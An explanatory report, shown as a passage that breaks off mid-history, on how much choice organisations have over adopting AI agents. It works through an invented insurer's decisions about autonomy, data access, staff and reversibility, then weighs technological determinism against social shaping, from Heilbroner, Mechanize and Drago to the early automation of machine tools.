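# How much choice organisations have over the course of AI agent adoption

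## What does an organisation decide when it deploys AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps and takes actions such as sending a message, buying something or changing computer code. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense. The AI industry billed 2025 as "the year of agents" (Hadfield and Koh, *An Economy of AI Agents*, 2025), and managers in many lines of work have since had to decide what to do about agents.

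Deploying AI agents involves several separate decisions, although managers often hear that technology and competition have already settled the matter. An organisation firmly controls some of these decisions, shares others with its suppliers or with lawmakers, and makes a few without noticing. The example of an invented company makes them easier to tell apart.

### An insurer, its supplier and a developer

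Suppose a customer of a mid-sized home and car insurer reports a burst pipe. Three kinds of AI could help with the claim. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, distinguished them in a talk to American regulators in August 2026, recorded in the minutes of their national association (NAIC 2026). Predictive AI scores or flags things, so it could mark the claim as ordinary or suspicious. Generative AI produces content, such as a summary of the plumber's report. Agentic AI works through a series of steps towards a goal. Here it could read the report, check the policy, ask the customer for photographs, order an estimate and send the money. Imsirovic warned that an agent's error can trigger others and spread through a workflow before a person can step in.

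The insurer is the deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services. The EU's AI Act similarly defines a deployer as a body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal use (European Commission, *Article 3*). The developer is the company that builds and supplies the underlying AI model. There is often a third firm between them. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish agent companies that build their own models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, from those that adapt other companies' models for particular uses, such as Harvey and Sierra. Our insurer probably buys its claims software from the second kind. By the time it does, the developer has already shaped much of the agent's behaviour through training, filters and standing instructions that users generally cannot see.

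### Six decisions

The insurer must decide whether to adopt agents, when, in what form, and on what terms for the people affected. Form is the largest decision because it covers the agent's tasks, permissions, and access to data and tools, as well as how to reverse the deployment.

| Decision | In the insurer's case | Who usually settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether and when to adopt | Buy a claims agent this year, later or never | The insurer |
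| Which tasks | Burst pipes only, or injury claims too | The insurer, from what suppliers sell |
| What the agent may do without approval | Advise, pay, refuse | The insurer, unless the law reserves a step for a person |
| Which data and tools it can reach | Policy files, medical records, the payment system | The insurer grants access; the supplier's design determines what the agent needs |
| What happens to the staff | Cut, retrain, move or hire | The insurer, subject to labour law and any union agreement |
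| Whether a way back remains | Keep skilled handlers, old procedures and exit rights | The insurer and the supplier, through the contract |

No supplier or regulator can make the insurer buy a claims agent, but the company may adopt one without clearly deciding to. Imsirovic described firms that add a tool to an existing process without changing the process or who is responsible for it. The pilot works, more people use it for more things, and the company notices only later that its procedures haven't kept up. The insurer also can't keep agents out of its business entirely. PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026) reports that consumers have started to send their own agents to collect quotes and compare premiums, and that insurers are opening their sales channels to these agents with conditions attached. An insurer that deploys no agents must still decide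 how to treat those acting for customers.

Organisations decide when to deploy AI agents, but sources differ on how far adoption has progressed. *Cytora CEO says Zurich proves agentic AI is beyond pilots* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports the view of a software supplier's chief executive, based on his firm's deployment at a large insurer. Two months later, Imsirovic told the regulators that agentic AI was still mostly in early pilots. Both can be right, since one customer may be well ahead of the rest, but the supplier has a commercial interest in its claim. An insurer that waited in 2026 was one of many that did so.

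The choice of tasks largely determines how much is at risk. Suppliers offer agents for a wide range of work. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) covers a product that its maker, CLARA Analytics, calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims. Most of the agents Imsirovic saw in use had simpler tasks, such as answering common questions or helping with research. Our insurer could buy the whole product, or start with burst-pipe claims if the supplier sells the parts separately.

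An organisation that deploys an AI agent decides how much the agent may do without asking. It has more freedom here than people tend to assume, because a more capable agent need not be given more autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can run alone on simple work. They define five levels by the user's role, which from least to most autonomy are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

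Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned a similar idea into a company procedure at ExxonMobil. They grade what an agent can do and what it may do on two separate five-step scales, and capability sets only the upper limit of permission. Translated to claims, the permission scale would run roughly like this:

1. A handler calls on the agent for single jobs, such as reading an invoice.
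2. The agent recommends paying $1,800 for the ceiling, and the handler pays.
3. The agent makes the payment under supervision, either with approval or with some means of reversing or limiting a mistake.
4. The agent settles claims by itself within goals and limits that managers set beforehand.
5. The agent runs claims under a general policy, with no routine human intervention.

ExxonMobil gives both of the systems in the paper one level less autonomy than they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt the systems that depend on the data, so a person approves the consequential actions. The other helps engineers interpret reports from oil and gas wells. It only advises, partly because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down the well. Two systems described by the company's own staff cannot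 show how common this is, but they do show that an AI system's capability does not determine how much an organisation allows it to do.

Lawmakers can take part of this decision away from organisations. A New Jersey bill would forbid insurers to let AI make the final decision to deny home, car and flood claims, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, as Santiago reports in *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials* (2026). A Florida bill would have let AI assist with claims but required a qualified person to decide any denial or reduction. An industry representative objected that limits on AI could slow claims and that AI can reduce errors, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida House Panel Passes Bill Requiring Human Touch on Claims Denials* (2025). *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*, from the bill tracker FastDemocracy, shows that the bill passed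 the House on 5 March 2026 but died in a Senate committee eight days later. Where no such law exists, the insurer sets the limit, but lawyers for policyholders suggest in Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling* that the way an insurer sets up its AI may help customers who sue it for bad faith.

An organisation can limit an agent's access to data and tools separately from requiring approval for its actions. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator, which has very little power to act even if it runs all day unsupervised. With access to the payment system, it would have more. Suppliers increasingly offer more powerful tools like this. Imsirovic cited a review of more than 177,000 agent tools by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, working with the Bank of England. Over 16 months, tools that change something in an outside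 system rose from about a quarter of usage to 65 per cent. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in one year.

He also cited an experiment in which the institute gave AI models ten times the computing budget in simulated cyberattacks, and their performance improved by 59 per cent with no retraining. An insurer, or its supplier, can therefore change what an agent can do without changing the model, so approving the model does not settle what the agent will be capable of.

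The employer has more say than anyone over what happens to the 400 handlers. A supplier may base its price on job cuts, but the insurer can let numbers fall as people leave, move handlers to harder claims, or hire. Claims Journal reported in September 2026 that State Farm, a very large American insurer, would add 3,000 claims jobs the next year. Storms and customer numbers also affect staffing, so the planned hiring does not show the effect of agents. In the EU, deployers of systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk must inform affected workers and their representatives beforehand, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, but the employer still makes the decision. Lawmakers have also postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026.

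How to reverse a deployment is the easiest decision to forget, since preparing for it costs money now and helps only if something goes wrong. Under the ExxonMobil procedure, a system can go from acting to advising without a new assessment of its abilities. To take the same step, our insurer would need enough handlers who still know the work, a switch that stops the agent, and records good enough to restore a safe state. It would also need contract terms, such as the right to test the product and notice of important updates, which Imsirovic said can be much harder to obtain. Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, wanted companies to plan for an agent's failure as they plan for the disappearance of a key employee.

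### Helping the handler or replacing the handler

An organisation can use the same AI product to help a person do a task, which is called augmentation, or to do the task in the person's place, which is called automation.

Suppose an insurer's agent drafts a decision on every claim and a handler must sign it. In an eight-hour day, a handler who signs 20 claims has 24 minutes for each, enough to read the plumber's report, ring the customer and overrule the draft, while one who signs 200 has under two and a half minutes. The insurer can truthfully state in both cases that a human approves every claim, but in the second the claims are effectively automated, even though the model is the same. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping among the open problems of agents that need only occasional approval. Imsirovic asked insurers whether the reviewer has enough information, time and authority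 to question the result, and he thought a company should be able to produce a case in which a reviewer did so.

How an organisation can use an agent still depends on the model's accuracy. If the agent gets one claim in five wrong, no staffing plan will let it replace handlers. If it gets one in a thousand wrong, the finance department will start to see 24 minutes per claim as waste. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to assist people first and then, as their abilities grow, to take over whole tasks, leaving people with judgment, oversight and relationships. Even if they are right, organisations can decide how to redesign jobs, because a job is a collection of tasks. An insurer that automates burst pipe claims could give its handlers more time for injured claimants, or it could dismiss half the handlers.

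### One firm, a sector, an economy

In this report, trajectory means the path that adoption takes over years, in terms of its speed, the tasks involved, the amount of human approval and the effect on workers. The insurer, the insurance sector and the economy each have a trajectory, and influence over one does not extend to the next.

An insurer with 1 per cent of the market can decide that a person will handle every claim. If every rival automates completely, agents will handle 99 per cent of the sector's claims instead of 100. The insurer can choose how it handles its own claims, but it has almost no influence over the rest of the sector unless its example persuades others. Its freedom to choose may even depend on being an exception, because a promise that a person will always answer can win customers for a small insurer but is less of an advantage once every insurer makes it.

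A sector can also make choices that no single member can. By May 2026, 24 US states and the District of Columbia had adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, according to the NAIC (2026). The bulletin confirms that existing insurance law applies to AI systems and sets expectations for testing and supplier oversight. A requirement that applies to every competitor puts none of them at a disadvantage. Some risks are also visible only across the sector. Imsirovic pointed out that if many insurers depend on one provider, each sees only its own dependence, and a single weakness can affect them all at once.

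Across the whole economy, the course of adoption also depends on what developers build, what displaced claims handlers earn elsewhere and what governments allow. Shahidi and colleagues warn that adopting agents can be rational for each consumer and each firm and still leave everyone worse off than they could have been. Insurers, for instance, could buy agents to contest claims and customers could buy agents to pursue them, until both sides are paying for agents and neither has gained an advantage over the other.

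### Four tests of choice

An organisation can record and announce a decision about AI agents without changing the course of their adoption. Four tests help show whether a choice was real, and each example below fails one of them.

1. A workable alternative existed. The insurer compares three claims products and picks one, but all three run on the same developer's model, and a fault in that model would have reached it in any case. It chose a supplier. It had no choice of model.
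2. Choosing it was survivable. The insurer could have a senior handler investigate every claim from scratch. Suppose that this adds $60 to a $1,000 policy and no rival follows. Customers who compare prices leave, and within a few years the insurer sells itself to a competitor.
3. It changed the result. Managers require a handler's signature on every refusal. The handlers sign 200 a day and overturn none, so the same customers get the same letters as before.
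4. The difference lasted. The insurer limits its agent to advice while its rivals let theirs pay. Two years later the supplier withdraws the advisory version, and the insurer switches to automatic payment on the same terms as everyone else.

The answers can differ between an organisation and its sector. A signature rule that gives handlers 24 minutes per claim may pass all four tests for the insurer and fail the third for the sector. Managers can estimate the first two answers at the time, but the last two require hindsight and a guess at what would have happened otherwise, which is partly why historians and sociologists still dispute how far people steered older technologies. Survival and duration are also matters of degree, and a choice that fails a test may still have been worth making. For example, a two-year delay has little effect on the sector's trajectory but matters a good deal to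 a handler who is two years from retirement.

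## Does technology set its own course, or do people shape it?

Two schools of thought give opposite answers. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines social outcomes. According to Chandler's *Technological or Media Determinism*, the American economist Thorstein Veblen apparently coined the term. Many sociologists now use it as an insult. Social shaping is the view that interests, institutions and choices determine which designs succeed and what they do.

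Determinists usually make two claims, and one can be true without the other. MacKenzie and Wajcman's *Introductory essay* (1999) distinguishes a theory of technology, in which technology changes of its own accord or follows science, from a theory of society, in which those changes cause social ones. A manager at the insurer may hear a colleague make both claims in one meeting, arguing that AI claims agents will arrive and improve whatever the company does, and that their arrival will determine how many claims handlers it employs. The history of invention may support the prediction about arrival without being evidence for the one about staffing.

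### Heilbroner and Merton

The economist Robert Heilbroner carefully defended technological determinism in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He began with Karl Marx's claim that "The hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. He asked whether technology develops in a fixed sequence, and whether a given technology then determines the social order around it.

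Heilbroner thought that technologies develop in a roughly fixed order, so a society can't reach hydroelectric plants before it has mastered steam, or nuclear power before electricity. As evidence, he noted that inventors often arrive at the same thing at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps ahead (nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700), and that scientists can forecast broad capabilities decades ahead. He admitted that this fell well short of proof, and added two underlying reasons. People can't apply knowledge that nobody has, and they can't build what their workshops can't make. Hero of Alexandria made a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needed large iron cylinders cast with some accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder. Such skill depends on specialised industries and on capital that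 a society accumulates slowly.

This part of determinism holds for AI agents too. In 1995, no insurer could have bought an AI agent to handle claims. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises determinism but credits it with drawing attention to hard constraints on future AI, such as energy and the limits of communication between agents.

Heilbroner was more cautious about society. He argued that a production technology needs a certain kind of workforce and supervision. Craftsmen could work a hand-mill at home and at their own hours, whereas the steam-mill needed workers in one place, on a schedule set by the machinery. But the Soviet Union ran much the same machines as the capitalist countries, and Japan had women office workers and great newspapers with almost no typewriters or typesetting machines. He accepted what the philosopher William James called "soft determinism". The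 computer would certainly bring technicians and bureaucrats, he wrote, but nobody could tell whether they would work under capitalism or communism.

Heilbroner also conceded that although the general level of technology may follow its own sequence, "its areas of application certainly reflect social influences". His example was the system of interchangeable parts, which was introduced in France and then independently in England but failed to take root in either country. It succeeded in America, mainly because the government backed it, labour was expensive and there were no guilds. Organisations that deploy AI agents decide how to apply the technology, which is where he thought people had most influence.

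The sociologist Robert Merton studied the simultaneous inventions that Heilbroner used as evidence. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that the history of science records thousands of cases in which researchers made similar discoveries independently, which he called multiples. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 of them in 1922 and asked, "Given the boat and the steam engine, is not the steamboat inevitable?" Merton went further in a 1961 paper, quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*, and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that seem to have a single author. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's findings were unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. This should not happen if a discovery depends on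 one exceptional mind. Merton did think that a genius speeds up discovery by doing the work of many lesser scientists.

A list of multiples (discoveries made independently more than once) can't show how many discoveries people would have missed altogether, and for decades nobody tested at scale whether breakthroughs tend to come as multiples, as Merton thought. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tested this with more than 40 million journal articles. It counted papers as multiples when they independently displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later authors cited the new papers instead. Breakthroughs did tend to come as multiples, but the number of papers per breakthrough had a long tail, with a few very large groups. This does not fit the Poisson distribution that Merton's model predicts and that independent chance hits would produce. Two papers can also displace the same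 reference without making the same discovery, so this is a looser test than Merton's idea requires.

Merton's hypothesis also has a social condition, which people tend to leave out when they cite him. He wrote that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when both the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators attend to the problem, and that social needs can direct their attention. Seventeenth-century scientists studied the moon's motion partly because sailors needed a way to find their longitude. That need alone was not enough, since Isaac Newton's lunar theory also required the mechanics he had worked out in the *Principia*. Merton therefore gives determinists good reason to think that people will find what they look for once they can, but much less reason to think that they were bound to look for it.

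### The argument that the future of AI is already written

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply the determinist case directly to AI agents in *The future of AI is already written*. The essay was published in October 2025 by Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They conclude that deciding between agents that take over entire jobs and tools that assist people is a "false choice". Their argument has seven steps.

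1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before people learned to grind lenses. People discover this "tech tree" and do not design it.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, invention follows quickly. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Computing power sufficient to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, by the essay's estimate, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.
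3. Isolated societies converge. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years when they met in 1519, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
4. People can hold back a technology only if it has a good substitute. Countries could restrict nuclear energy because they had coal, oil and gas. Nothing could replace nuclear weapons, so many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and America's controls on encryption failed as well.
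5. AI has no substitute, because in principle a machine can do any task. A nation that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind.
6. Agents that replace people will outcompete tools that assist them. Someone with a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm still has to be in the room to clean it. A thousand autonomous robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there, and the same goes for virtually every job.
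7. Someone will therefore build agents that fully substitute for human labour. The only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

Barnett and colleagues argue that giving up a transformative technology is not possible. They expect the objection that the world stopped human cloning, and answer that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. They also allow that AI will assist workers in the short run, while its abilities are limited, and that "Delaying or regulating its use may be possible."

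That last concession covers much of what an organisation decides. An insurer that waits two years, or uses its agent only for burst-pipe claims, is delaying or regulating use. Nearly all of the essay is about which technologies people will create. It mentions individual companies in one sentence, predicting that those that don't recognise the coming automation will struggle or have to adapt. The examples can't support that prediction, because they concern inventors, civilisations and governments. Supporting it would require evidence of how much competitive pressure a firm faces when it uses the technology differently from its rivals.

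The room-cleaning example also compares the human labour needed per room without counting the damage caused by mistakes. A thousand robots with the same fault can damage a thousand rooms before anyone notices. Even if a hotel buys the robots and they work well, its managers still decide whether a person inspects the rooms, which guests can ask for a human cleaner, and what happens to the cleaning staff. Fully automating the task may make some of these choices expensive, but the example does not show that it removes them.

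### The case for social shaping

The classic study on the other side is about the bicycle. In *The social construction of facts and artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker proposed to study machines the way sociologists had begun to study scientific facts. Those sociologists tried to explain accepted and rejected beliefs in the same way, without treating a belief's truth as the reason people came to hold it. Pinch and Bijker applied this approach to successful and failed designs.

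The penny-farthing of the 1870s had pedals fixed to a front wheel whose large size made it fast. Athletic young men admired it, but many women and older riders found it dangerous, and many people thought it improper for a woman to ride one. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretative flexibility, meaning that different social groups see the same object differently and so want different problems solved. Makers responded with tricycles, smaller front wheels and other designs. Harry Lawson's "Bicyclette" of 1879 had a chain to the rear wheel, much like a modern bicycle, but sold badly.

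The air-filled tyre shows how such disagreements end. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, which sporting cyclists did not regard as a problem. The cyclists laughed at it until riders with air tyres began to win races, and then they wanted it too, for speed. Pinch and Bijker use the term "closure" for the point at which the groups come to regard the problem as solved and one design stabilises. By the late 1890s the low "safety" bicycle had become the normal one. According to *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, which summarises the study, several machines had once had an equal claim to the name "bicycle", and the historian's task is to explain how one of them became *the* bicycle.

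AI agents in claims work still have a good deal of interpretative flexibility, meaning that different groups can understand them differently. A finance director may see a saving, a handler may see an assistant or a replacement, and a customer may see faster payment or an obstacle to reaching a person. The problem suppliers set out to solve, and for whom, will partly determine whether they mostly sell agents that advise on claims or agents that pay them.

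The bicycle study only partly supports the case for choice. Air tyres really were faster, whatever any group thought of them. The groups also had unequal power, which the original approach tends to neglect, so *The Social Construction of Technology* proposes adding structural influences from organisational sociology and political economy. For example, an insurer's board and an injured claimant both have a view of what a claims agent is for, but only the board signs the contract. Finally, a design that people chose can be as hard for a latecomer to escape as one that nature imposed, as someone who wanted a penny-farthing in 1905 would have found.

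MacKenzie and Wajcman accept that determinism is partly right about society. They discuss the historian Lynn White's claim that the stirrup brought about feudalism, since it let mounted warriors fight at full force and so required a landed class to pay for horses and armour. They reply that the stirrup may have done this among the Franks, but it had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England. The outcome also depended on the decline of trade, which had made land the only reliable source of wealth, and on whether rulers could seize land to give to knights. Marx's hand-mill example has a similar problem. In an article on Marx, Donald MacKenzie cites work by the historian Marc Bloch, which suggests that feudal lords tried to choose which mill people used, suppressing hand-mills because they could extract more dues from centralised water-mills.

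They reject determinism more firmly as a theory of technology. Inventions that seem to have been made independently more than once often turn out, on closer inspection, to differ in important ways, which weakens the evidence from multiples. They agree that new technology mostly comes from modifying existing technology, but engineers can use what they inherit in more than one way, and their goals help to explain which way they choose.

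They also worry that determinism makes people passive, because it focuses their attention on adapting to technology instead of shaping it. Recent AI policy debates show signs of this. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, at which industry witnesses often argued that AI was unavoidable and that laws to limit its spread were neither possible nor desirable. "The AI genie is already out of the bottle", said William Dally of the chip company NVIDIA. Senator Richard Blumenthal used similar reasoning to conclude that attempts to pause AI were unfeasible. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds the same pattern in essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who present advanced AI as the continuation of a path that humanity was already on. It argues that this hides the decisions of particular firms and investors. The claim that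 adoption is inevitable could be true even if it benefits the people who make it, but a manager who hears it should check whether the speaker is selling something.

Langdon Winner, a political theorist, thought some designs settle political questions before anyone uses them. MacKenzie and Wajcman describe two versions of his argument. In one, a designer builds in a preference, knowingly or not. Winner's example was the New York builder Robert Moses, whose low bridges over the Long Island parkways supposedly kept out buses and therefore the poor and black New Yorkers who relied on them. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later pointed out that the rules already barred buses from the parkways, so the bridges may have made little difference. In the other version, a whole technology fits some social arrangements better than others. Winner feared that relying on plutonium for energy would push governments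 to increase surveillance to prevent theft. MacKenzie and Wajcman note that the modest reprocessing of nuclear fuel since then has not restricted civil liberties, but think the general form of the argument still deserves attention.

Winner's general point is still useful to a deployer, although both of his examples are doubtful. Suppose a supplier's claims screen has a large button to approve the agent's draft but no way to amend it, so a handler who disagrees must start the claim again from scratch. After a few months, handlers will mostly have stopped changing decisions, even though no manager decided that they should.

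### Momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes took a position between the two schools. His main idea was momentum, meaning that a large technical system becomes harder to change as money, skills and rules build up around it. He therefore thought that social shaping describes a system well in its early years, when people can shape it fairly freely, and that determinism describes it once it is large and old and influences people more than they influence it.

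His study of the German chemical industry shows how this can happen, with each decision making the next harder to refuse. Engineers at BASF learned before the First World War to make ammonia under very high pressure, and the wartime need for explosives led the company to expand the process enormously. After the war its managers looked for other products that could use their specialised engineers and expensive equipment. They moved on to synthetic methanol and then to petrol made from coal. The petrol couldn't compete with cheap imported oil, but by 1933 IG Farben, the group that BASF had joined, had invested so much in making it that the group made an agreement with the new Nazi government to guarantee the price.

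Momentum consists of other people's investments, habits and contracts, rather than any logic of the technology's own. These can be undone, but for a deployer that becomes harder and more expensive over time. In the first year of a claims agent, the insurer still has the handlers and procedures it would need to go back. After five years the handlers may have left, every department may depend on the supplier's data format, and the insurer may have built its budget around the lower wage bill. An organisation therefore has most freedom over the form and terms of adoption early on, when it knows least about the consequences. Hughes developed the idea further in a comparison of how cities organised their electricity supply, which shows how much early choices can matter.

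### Which objections to Mechanize succeed?

When inventors arrive at the same technology, that does not show that people will use it in the same way. Bell's and Gray's 1876 filings are good evidence that someone would have invented the telephone by about 1880. But no one could have predicted from them that, for much of the twentieth century, a private company would run most American telephones while state post offices ran those in Britain and Germany.

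The same gap appears in the essay's most important example, nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues treat as the true test of whether humanity can control a technology. Only nine states have them, far fewer than could build them, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had. No state has exploded one in war since 1945. Part of the reason is that many states rely on an ally's weapons, a substitute of a kind, and that states with their own fear retaliation. The weapons exist, as one would expect from the essay's argument, but their owners have kept them under extremely tight limits for more than 80 years while competing with each other.

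Luke Drago replied directly to the essay in October 2025 with *Technocalvinism*, which compares Mechanize's view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who is saved and who is damned. Drago too has a commercial interest in the answer, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models aligned to individual users. Some of his objections are stronger than others.

The best known counterexample is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that separate civilisations all developed. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, although the Maya built a raised road more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people can push carts and wheelbarrows themselves, and that the Incas used llamas to carry goods. The example counts against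 the strong claim that societies facing similar problems must adopt the same solution. It is weaker evidence against the claim that competition pushes people to adopt more efficient technology, because the Aztecs had no neighbours with carts. Drago also agrees that the wheel was more efficient and that Mexico City now has plenty of cars. An insurer deciding whether to adopt AI agents has much closer competitors than the Aztecs did.

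Drago's point about renewable energy is better. Mechanize argues that people can restrict a technology only when it has a good substitute, but treats the existence of substitutes as fixed. Solar power was once far too expensive to replace coal. Governments subsidised it, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they produced more of them, and solar now competes with fossil fuels on cost. So people can create a substitute on purpose. Drago hopes that AI that helps people could improve in the same way until it can compete with AI that replaces them.

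The analogy has two weaknesses. First, electricity is the same to the customer whether it comes from coal or the sun, but an assisted worker will have to match an autonomous agent on quality and on cost, including the worker's wage. Second, governments paid for solar power's early, unprofitable years over decades, which no single insurer could have done for solar panels or could do for AI tools. Drago admits that he can't guarantee success. Part of his case also rested on how poor agents were in 2025, and they have improved a good deal since.

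Drago also argues that the Mechanize position is unfalsifiable. If people develop a technology, that confirms its time had come. If they don't, as with cloning, either it can't have offered a decisive advantage or not enough time has passed. The objection succeeds against the general theory, since Barnett and colleagues give no way to tell in advance which technologies are decisive and no date by which people must have adopted them. It is weaker against their prediction that agents will do virtually all human jobs, which could turn out to be false and would become a proper forecast if someone attached a year to it.

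Two of Drago's other objections don't refute Mechanize's argument. He notes that Mechanize is recruiting, and argues that anyone who really thought the outcome inevitable wouldn't need to do anything. But Barnett and colleagues say that people can hasten full automation, and they want it sooner because they expect it to bring cures for diseases and great wealth. That is consistent with thinking it inevitable. Drago also cites the Apollo programme and the donors who funded OpenAI when it was a non-profit as proof that people can bring a technology forward by decades. They probably can, but Mechanize argues only that full automation will happen and leaves the timing open.

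One claim in the essay still deserves to be taken seriously: in the long run, if agents that work alone become much cheaper and better than people with tools, a great deal of work will move to them, and refusing to build them in one place will not prevent it. The claim leaves open how long this takes, which tasks go first, who checks the work and what the displaced workers get. Those questions are up to deployers, their suppliers and lawmakers.

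### Scale and competition

In a 2015 article, the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a way to fit the two schools together. He thought scholars had used "technological determinism" mostly to dismiss arguments they disliked, and that the term was more useful as a name for a family of claims. These claims vary in how independent they consider technological change to be and in how strongly they hold that technology shapes society, so refuting one does not refute the others. Heilbroner, for instance, sees the sequence of inventions as fairly independent and the influence of machines on society as moderate. Barnett and colleagues go much further on both. Winner has little interest in whether technology develops by itself, but he takes its influence on society very seriously.

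Dafoe mainly proposes that determinists and their critics can both be right under different conditions, the most important being the scale of analysis. Someone who studies one workshop over two years sees people arguing, bargaining and changing their minds, while someone who studies a continent over two centuries sees steam replace muscle nearly everywhere, because the workshop arguments cancel out or are too small to notice. This fits Pinch and Bijker's study of the bicycle, which followed a few groups of riders and makers over about two decades, and Mechanize's evidence, which runs from the ancient world to the present and uses whole civilisations as its units of analysis.

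Dafoe also proposed a mechanism, military–economic adaptationism, to explain this pattern. When states fight and firms compete, those with more effective technology, and the organisation to go with it, tend to conquer, outsell or outgrow the rest, which survive by copying them. Over time this confines societies to a narrow range of paths, even though nobody intends it and technology has no will of its own. Heilbroner similarly thought that technology had come to seem like an impersonal force only under the market system, where cost and profit governed its spread and governments were too weak, or too committed to laissez-faire, to control it.

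For about two centuries Japan's rulers limited contact with foreigners and kept the peace at home, and gunmaking stagnated. In 1853 American warships arrived and demanded trade. The rulers' choice soon collapsed, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army, a navy and the factories to supply them. That choice had lasted for generations because nobody had challenged it.

Some choice should survive under this mechanism, because competition removes only the differences that affect who wins, and only as fast as winners displace losers. The insurer whose investigations added $60 to every policy soon lost its customers, but one that keeps a person on every refused claim for $2 a policy can probably do so for decades. Where two ways of using an agent cost about the same and work about as well, competition favours neither, so managers, unions, customers or lawmakers will decide. Dafoe treats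 his mechanism as a special case of a wider process of selection, which can also include the social-shaping accounts, since riders' tastes and public opinion helped select the safety bicycle, as price and war select other things.

People sometimes choose a technology for reasons other than cost or quality, such as control over their workers, although defenders of a winning design usually say it was cheaper or better. The historian David Noble argued that this happened with automated machine tools in American factories after the Second World War.

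## Could machine tools have been automated in another way?

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, shape metal by cutting it away. Factories use them to make the parts of almost every other machine. Until the 1950s a skilled machinist usually ran them by hand. The machinist read the drawing, clamped the metal in place, chose how fast the cutter turned and advanced, and moved it with cranks and levers. *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979) quotes an operator on why this takes skill. Drills wander off course. Metal that bends slightly in the clamp springs back on release, so a flat cut becomes a curved one. The cutter wears down until a slot comes out half a thousandth of an inch too small. A good machinist notices these problems by touch, sound and sight, and corrects them in time.

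Machinists also had some control over the pace of work, because managers rarely knew how long a job needed to take. Many limited their output to avoid a cut in the rate per piece or to make the work last when they feared layoffs.

Car makers already had automatic machinery, but each machine made one part in very large numbers. Machine tools mostly produce small batches of many different parts, so engineers needed controls that could switch easily from one part to the next. They could do this by storing the instructions on something replaceable, such as a tape. Making a machine follow a tape was fairly easy by the late 1940s, because wartime engineers had built similar controls for guns. Getting the right instructions onto the tape was harder, and engineers developed two ways of doing it.

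### Recording a machinist or writing a program

Record-playback stored a skilled worker's movements. The history *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011; first published in 1984) describes the system that Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee demonstrated at General Electric (GE) in 1947.

1. Someone made the first part by hand, or guided a stylus around a pattern, while sensors turned each movement into an electrical signal.
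2. A magnetic tape recorded the signals, with a separate channel for each direction of movement.
3. On playback, the control compared the machine's position with the recorded one and drove the motors to close the gap.

The machine repeated the movements to within a thousandth of an inch, about as accurately as the pattern-copying machines then on sale. Engineers could erase a mistake from the tape or cut out the pauses in which the machinist had stopped to measure. But somebody who knew how to cut metal had to make another recording for each new part.

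Numerical control (NC) drives the tool from a program written away from the machine. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, persuaded the US Air Force to back the idea in 1949. He hired the Servomechanisms Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952. The programmer turns the drawing into a mathematical description of the part, works out the path of the cutter, breaks that path into small steps and puts them on a tape as numbers. If the tape has to give the cutter's position at every thousandth of an inch, a curve ten inches long needs 10,000 positions. Graduate students prepared the first programs by hand, which was slow and tedious, and the MIT team soon turned to the university's first digital computer.

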